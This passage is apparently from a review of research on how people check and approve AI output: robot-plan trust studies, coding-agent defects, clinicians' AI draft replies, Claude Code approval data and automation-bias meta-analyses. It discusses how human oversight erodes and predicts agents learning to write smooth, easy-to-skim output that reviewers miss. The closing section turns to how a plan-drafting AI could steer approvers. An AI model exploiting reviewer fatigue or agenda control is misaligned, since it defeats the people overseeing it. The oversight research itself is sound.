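People can ask the AI to try again instead of editing a plan themselves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* with 30 online participants, who judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct. One of these three planners gave only a plan, another added an explanation, and the third let the participant pick a step from which it would rewrite the rest of the plan.

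| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust at the end, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model that revised its plan | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Participants tended to trust the model more, and judge its plans slightly less accurately, when it could revise them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have checked the revised plan less carefully because they assumed the planner would correct itself. The same model wrote the revision, which was not guaranteed to be better.

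Explanations raised the number of correct judgments to 1.76, but the researchers wrote them to state whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it, and participants read them before deciding. With the plain language model, participants decided before learning the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that explaining a plan helps people check it. Even after being told whether a plan was correct, people still made the wrong decision about 12% of the time.

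### Checking an agent's finished work

Agents increasingly do the work first and ask for approval afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent defect", which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

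Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
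| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages.)

The largest drop-off was between checking the agent's work at all and checking something relevant to the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the task's example, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Five times, participants had evidence of a defect in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

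More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no visible difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but fixing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that more time would have helped the others.

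After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it suggests that people approving the work of a usually correct agent will quickly become less alert again after a failure.

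In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether a better display could help people check an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

The first study showed that people miss small errors in such a record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

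The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the three designs were tested on different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing mistakes within a step.

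For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers using this interface and four using a version of the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
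| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface. They did not catch more errors, since the reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new interface than with the ordinary display, but with so few cases the size of that increase is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a very large effect).

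The tick marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers marked requirements by hand as met or unmet, following the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A display like this makes it easier to find what the agent reported, but the approver still needs another source to check whether the report is true. Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

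### Missed errors and the pull of a plan

The programmers left 61% of the silent defects in place, but the study had no comparison group writing the same functions alone, so this figure doesn't measure how much the agent influenced them. If programmers working alone would have made the same mistakes in 50% of tasks, the agent's code would have added 11 percentage points. If they would have made them in only 10%, it would have added 51. The studies of web searches, everyday tasks and robot plans also had no group working alone.

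Some people clearly noticed a problem and approved the work anyway. In the aquarium task, one participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, but considered that good enough. Accepting five recipes may have been sensible if finding the sixth wasn't worth the trouble.

A cleaner experiment would give three groups the same task. The first would plan without seeing the AI's plan. The second would look for faults in the AI's plan without having to approve or use it, and the third would approve it, edit it or replace it with their own. If the second group found a fault but the third approved the plan anyway, an inability to spot the fault could not explain the approval. If both groups missed the fault, the first group's plans would show whether people make the same mistake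 on their own.

The answer affects which safeguard is worth building. Better tests and clearer records help an approver who can't find the error. They would have done little for the pilots in Layton and colleagues' first case. The proposed route there contained no error, yet pilots accepted it in place of the wider detour that most chose when they planned for themselves.

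## Records from tools in daily use

People who use an AI at work approve its proposals every day, usually with other tasks waiting, whereas participants in an experiment approve only a few. Mistakes at work can also harm a patient or delete a company's data. The software logs these decisions, so researchers can see how people behave when the stakes, habits and workload are real. But the logs rarely show what a person would have decided alone. A hospital's system, for example, stores the AI's draft and the reply the patient received, not what the doctor would have written without the draft.

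### Draft replies to patients

In 2023, some American hospitals began using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a message came with a draft, the clinicians could click one button to start from it or another to start from a blank reply.

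On average, clinicians chose the draft for 20% of the replies where they had one. Primary-care nurses did so least (11%) and clinical pharmacists most (44%). Clinicians who wrote many replies tended to use drafts less, so the share across all 9,621 replies with a draft available was lower, at about one in seven.

These figures don't measure how often clinicians approved drafts without editing them, because a clinician who started from the draft may have rewritten every sentence. They also don't measure the drafts' influence, because someone who read the draft and then clicked "start blank reply" counts as not having used it, even if her own reply made the same points.

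*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. With drafts available, physicians spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were about 18% longer, although the time they spent composing them hardly changed. The paper doesn't report how many drafts the physicians used, but these results suggest that they were probably reading the drafts and that some of the AI's text was probably reaching patients.

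The study's examples show how differently doctors edit. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The doctor kept its first sentence and wrote that, without a recent injury, an X-ray was unlikely to show much. Another doctor kept most of a draft's friendly remarks but questioned the proposed dose. Judged by shared words, this second reply would look mostly like the AI's, even though the doctor had changed the medical advice. The software added a statement by default that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, so the statement is not evidence of a careful review.

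Use of AI drafts stayed low after these first trials. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024. Improved instructions to the model had raised the rate from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world trials, and that clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. By contrast, the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs.

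A clinician can have good reasons to ignore a draft even without finding an error in it. Some physicians in San Diego found the drafts wordy, impersonal or too likely to recommend an appointment. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch, because the AI adds errors and unnecessary details.

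### Errors in drafts that doctors review

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors in a simulation reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to a stomach virus.

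At least 65% of the doctors missed any given error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unchanged. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. Counting only unedited approvals would make these doctors look like careful reviewers. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

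The simulation had no group that answered the messages without drafts, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the drafts caused. Doctors writing their own replies would be very unlikely to make the same spelling mistake, but some might still have missed the child's illness.

Clinicians can use few drafts and still miss many errors in the ones they use, because they decide whether to start from a draft before checking it closely. Suppose a hospital's AI writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error, and doctors use 200 of them. If they choose by tone and length, about 10 of the drafts they use will contain an error. If they miss 65% of errors, six or seven will reach patients, compared with 32 or 33 if they had used every draft. Low use therefore keeps about 26 errors from reaching patients, although nobody noticed those errors, and each draft the doctors do use is as risky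 as it would be if they used them all.

Doctors might do better than this by discarding drafts that are obviously wrong, which would leave fewer errors, though ones that are harder to spot. But they might also rely on drafts when they are least able to check them. One physician in San Diego used them most when covering for colleagues, because she "did not know the patients as well".

### How programmers approve an agent's work

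Programmers who use a coding agent may have to approve its actions many times an hour. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. The company then began replacing these requests with an automated check for most subscribers. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives detailed figures on how people had handled the requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, since it was promoting the automated check and benefits when customers let its agent work for hours.

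Users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The rate alone shows little about how carefully people review requests, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.) About six in seven testers approved the command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Real users refuse about 3% of ordinary requests. If the testers did the same, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so they were probably paying some attention.

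The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, but people who use the tool at work see far more requests over months.

Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presented for approval. Plans may seem more worth reading than single commands because they come up less often and show where the work is going. But a rejection may only be a request for changes, and Claude then writes the next version too. The figure also doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the flawed ones. In the laboratory study by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed and correct plans about equally.

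People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

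More interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more closely. The settings could also explain them, because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can refuse it. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions are also likely to be those who have had good results with it.

The amount of AI work to review has itself become a problem. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In an average turn, Claude took about ten actions and wrote 2,400 words, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical instruction led to about 3,200 words of output for users rated as experts, who are best able to find mistakes, compared with 600 for those rated as novices.

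A language model also classified each decision in these sessions by who had made it. It attributed about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to users, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. This suggests that users still set the direction, but it doesn't show how many of those planning decisions they would have reached alone, because the model had to choose either Claude or the user even when Claude suggested an approach and the user agreed.

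### Earned trust or fading scrutiny

A high approval rate may mean that users have come to trust the agent through experience. Someone who has watched it succeed hundreds of times has reason to check less. If each request takes ten seconds to check and one in 10,000 is harmful, finding a harmful one takes about 28 hours of checking on average. That much checking is worthwhile if the command would destroy a company's only copy of its data, but not if the damage would take an afternoon to repair.

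Earned trust does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it should make people relax about minor mistakes but stay alert to serious ones. Users' willingness to reject plans fits this pattern, but the testers' approval of clearly dangerous commands does not. Neither do many users' settings, which remove the check on harmful commands as well as harmless ones. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had told Claude Code to run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

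Anthropic also examined sessions its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work.

For single commands, the evidence therefore fits users checking less carefully over time better than it fits earned trust alone. For plans, the high rejection rate suggests that many people still pay attention, though nobody has measured how often they catch a bad plan. Anthropic or an employer could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake plan with a known fault into ordinary work. If experienced users rejected the fakes as often as new users did but approved more of the real plans, their trust would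 look earned.

### Marking likely errors

Software can also direct people's attention to the parts of a draft that need checking. Fortune (2024) describes a field experiment in which 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports that an experimental tool highlighted text that might be false in orange and text that matched the prompt or other sources in purple. The tool also listed in blue anything from the prompt that the AI had left out.

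The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds or none. Those who saw two kinds checked the text more carefully for errors and omissions than those who saw none, without taking much longer. The researchers concluded that using two kinds gave the best balance between accuracy and speed. Accenture, which took part in the research, also advises clients on using AI and presents such "friction" as good for business.

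The highlighting both interrupted people and showed them where to look, so the experiment can't separate these effects. A group with highlights in random places would help to separate them. If the professionals mainly followed the marks, they might overlook errors the tool didn't mark, much as the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them. Participants with highlighting were no more likely to say it had made them more accurate. Renée Gosline, who led the research at MIT, thinks people overestimate their ability to spot an AI's errors. If so, they may not ask for tools of this kind.

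### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents erodes human review. A user must finish her own task while also approving the agent's actions, following its changing plan and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming it will do exactly what its plan describes. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skills needed to notice mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to step in.

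Training could then make the problem worse, even if no developer intended it. Developers often use people's approval to judge and improve their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would check this output even less, and the next round of training would reward it again.

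Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and some steps of their argument have better evidence than others. The test with planted commands supports the claim that approvers lose focus within a session. The evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from studies of other uses of AI and automation. The training loop is still a prediction, which researchers could test by training an agent on users' approvals and checking whether reviewers miss more errors in its later plans than in its earlier ones.

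Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that clearer explanations and records will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or become anchors themselves, and no display can remove the fatigue of a long session.

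The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers regular breaks and practice without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

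They also recommend automated checks to supplement human review. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, far more than the testers did. It also spares users most of the approval requests that tire them, but this gives them less practice at reviewing commands. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, and that user may not have examined a command for weeks.

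## Pooled results, resistance to AI advice and how much reliance is justified

Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, which raises the question of whether people and AI decide better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied this question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

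The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A negative value means the pair did worse than the comparison.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
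| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People chose among fixed options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 of the 370 effects came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. An approver who accepts or rejects a plan is doing a decision task, while rewriting the plan is closer to a creation task.

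Whether the AI or the people were better at the task made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same display and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI identified 73% of fake hotel reviews correctly, people alone 55%, and the pairs 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the pairs 90%. People would have done as well as the pairs on the hotel reviews by following the AI on a random 78% of them and their own judgment on the rest. Following the AI at random could not have produced 90% on the birds, so people must have had some idea of when to trust it.

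The loss of 0.54 where the AI was better suggests that people overruled it too often or in the wrong places, rather than that they followed it too much. When answers are either right or wrong, a pair can do worse than the AI alone only if the person changes more of its right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made the same comparison for generative AI, the kind that drafts texts and plans. AI agents found the studies and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 on average. Gains were larger in smaller experiments, so this average may be too high. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored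 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, so the earlier contrast between deciding and creating may partly reflect which tasks the AI was better at. Pairs also did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### How often people follow wrong advice

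Rosbach and colleagues cite an older pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A doctor who errs in 30% of cases when working alone would err in about 38% when given wrong advice.

A poster abstract, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), reports a much larger figure, a pooled odds ratio of 4.89 (confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18) across five studies of radiologists. For the beginners who read mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues, the ratio is almost 16, but that includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. If these beginners would have got about 49% right on their own, as the rough calculation for that experiment suggested, the odds ratio for the harm is about 4.

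*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that ignoring good advice was the bigger problem. It pooled six of the authors' own studies, in which more than 300 medical professionals diagnosed knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. The clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, with rates ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays.

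The paper's text and its table give slightly different scores for the two kinds of mistake, but both imply that clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice about one time in six, and kept a wrong answer despite right advice about two times in three. They followed right advice roughly twice as often as wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice may explain part of this reluctance, but clinicians who judge first can also switch readily and correctly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the AI contradicted clinicians' first diagnosis 499 times, and they accepted its answer 395 times. Their final diagnosis was correct in 379 of those 395 cases, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected the AI's answer.

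Specialists examining the esophagus did less well in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis, twice as often as they corrected a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion.

### Aversion and appreciation

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes algorithm aversion as a drop in reliance after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated this effect in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to stake a bonus on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

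This is usually an overreaction. Suppose a forecaster has seen an algorithm get 17 of 20 predictions right. By Laplace's rule of succession, its next prediction has an 18/22, or 82%, chance of being right. If that prediction is wrong, the chance for the one after it falls to 18/23, or 78%. If she is right only 70% of the time herself, she should keep following the algorithm.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019. In estimation and forecasting tasks, people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from other people. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment, and among professional forecasters. The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail.

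*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that later studies have found aversion to AI advice, appreciation of it, or neither, and that recent evidence mostly shows people using advice from AI and from humans about equally. According to a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the results are mixed because people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human.

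A study that compares AI with a human adviser can't show how much either one influences people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias among civil servants, meaning they followed an algorithm's prediction no more than an equivalent one from a human expert. The result would be the same whether they followed both closely or ignored both.

Choosing an adviser is also different from seeing its proposal on the screen. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose whose forecasts to rely on. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI's label on every sample, and many kept copying its error after noticing that it made mistakes. An approver is usually in the same position as these participants, because her employer has already chosen the AI.

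People seem to resist AI advice more in criminal justice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Several other studies report that people often override such recommendations, and the first randomised trial found no effect.

### Experience with AI

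*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people's reliance on AI depends on what they know about it. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

In a statistical model, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. The 16% estimate is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

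The curve also shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to switch. The researchers made each recommendation right or wrong at random, so it was no more reliable than a coin toss. Participants couldn't know this, and they could reasonably believe the statement, attached to half of the recommendations, that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training".

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

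Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians in trials in which the advice was wrong. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and people were not randomly assigned to military training.

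Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The number of trials in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer and gave them no reason to change it.

The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Among the civilians, this information made almost no difference.

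### What makes people follow or resist

Confidence in one's own ability is the factor most consistently linked to resisting AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who failed every practice round switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise found that experts and more confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another study who relied mainly on their own judgment.

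According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the task, the interface and accountability as factors that affect the size of automation bias.

Financial incentives can have a similar effect to accountability. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when their answers affected their pay. Similarly, the oncologists in Toronto chose fewer machine-made plans once real patients were going to receive them.

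On this evidence, a busy approver working outside her specialty will tend to follow the AI, and a specialist who has already committed to an answer will tend to resist it. But much of the evidence comes from comparing different people or different studies, and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, specialists are usually more confident, more accurate and more exposed to blame than other staff, so it is hard to say which of these makes them resist.

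### The best weight on an AI's estimate

For numerical estimates, statistics gives the exact weight an approver should put on the AI's figure. Suppose the doctor's estimate of the right drip rate is typically off by σh and the AI's by σa. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If she gives the AI a weight of w, the average squared error of her final figure is:

w² × σa² + (1 − w)² × σh²

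A larger w lets in more of the AI's error and less of her own. The total is smallest at:

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

This is the rule w = r / (1 + r) from the discussion of weight on advice, except that r is now the AI's actual precision relative to the doctor's, instead of what she believes it to be. The table compares the best weight with the 0.4 she used in the opening example.

| Doctor's typical error | AI's typical error | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at 0.4 |
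|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 12.6 |

If the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, a weight of 0.4 on the AI's draft is slightly too low, but she loses almost no accuracy. If the AI's errors are twice as large as hers, 0.4 is twice the best weight, and she ends up exactly as accurate as if she had never seen the draft. If her errors are larger than the AI's, she gives the draft far too little weight but is still much more accurate than she would be alone.

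The best weight also changes when the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. She may have learned from the same guidelines that shaped the AI, or picked up its errors as Vicente and Matute's participants did. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the best weight becomes:

w = (σh² − ρ × σh × σa) / (σh² + σa² − 2 × ρ × σh × σa)

For typical errors of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives zero, so any weight she puts on the AI's figure makes her less accurate.

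### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

An approver who can only accept or reject an AI's proposal cannot average it with their own judgment. For such choices, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. It then separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

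Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right about each scan. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 clear scans and 40% of the 50 blurred ones. The radiologist can expect at most 70 right answers, by following the AI on the clear scans and overruling it on the blurred ones, compared with 60 if she always follows it.

This radiologist follows the AI on 70 scans, 35 of each kind, and gets 54 right. If those 70 had included all the clear scans, she would have got 66 right. Guo and colleagues call the 12 right answers she loses by following on the wrong scans discrimination loss. She loses another four by following too often, which they call reliance loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the most right answers that choosing case by case could add to the score of the radiologist or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Here that maximum is 10.

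Her hospital might conclude that she trusts the AI too much and tell her to follow it less. If she then followed it on just 50 scans, still split evenly between clear and blurred, she would get only 50 right. Until she can tell the clear scans from the blurred ones, following the more accurate AI less often means she gets more scans wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their answers alongside its own would have improved the results very little. In that experiment,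 telling participants how accurate the AI was did more than heatmaps to help them decide when to follow it.

The third experiment compared seeing the AI's answer first with judging first. Its data come from a 2021 study by Fogliato and two other researchers, not from the later study of dog X-rays. Online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers saw no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders. Guo and colleagues found that judging first brought people's reliance closer to the ideal level, but with slightly higher discrimination loss. Their method needs an unaided answer to each case. People who saw the AI's answer from the start did not give one, so the comparison depends on how well other answers can stand in for theirs.

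If this result holds up, a judge-first order can keep an approver from relying too heavily on the AI overall, but she will still need help recognising which proposals to reject. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show how the AI's answers relate to the truth, for example where it tends to be right and where it tends to fail, and not only how it reached an answer. For a treatment plan, someone would first have to decide what counts as failing, as the panel of psychiatric specialists did when it rated the antidepressants.

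## How much leverage the findings imply for an AI that drafts the plans

The rule for how much weight to give an AI's estimate assumes that the AI's figures are too low as often as they are too high. An AI that drafts plans may instead err in the same direction every time, because of a flaw in its training or because its developer profits from certain plans.

An AI that drafts plans can influence what people approve in three ways. It can choose which plans the approver considers, its draft can shift her judgment toward what it proposes, and she may approve the draft without reading or editing it. Most of the experiments measured the shift in judgment or counted drafts left unchanged. Fewer studied the choice of plans, although it influences even an unbiased approver.

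### Choosing which plans exist

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power someone gains from being able to make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. They had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who want the largest budget that voters will pass. If voters reject the proposal, they get a fallback budget that the official doesn't control.

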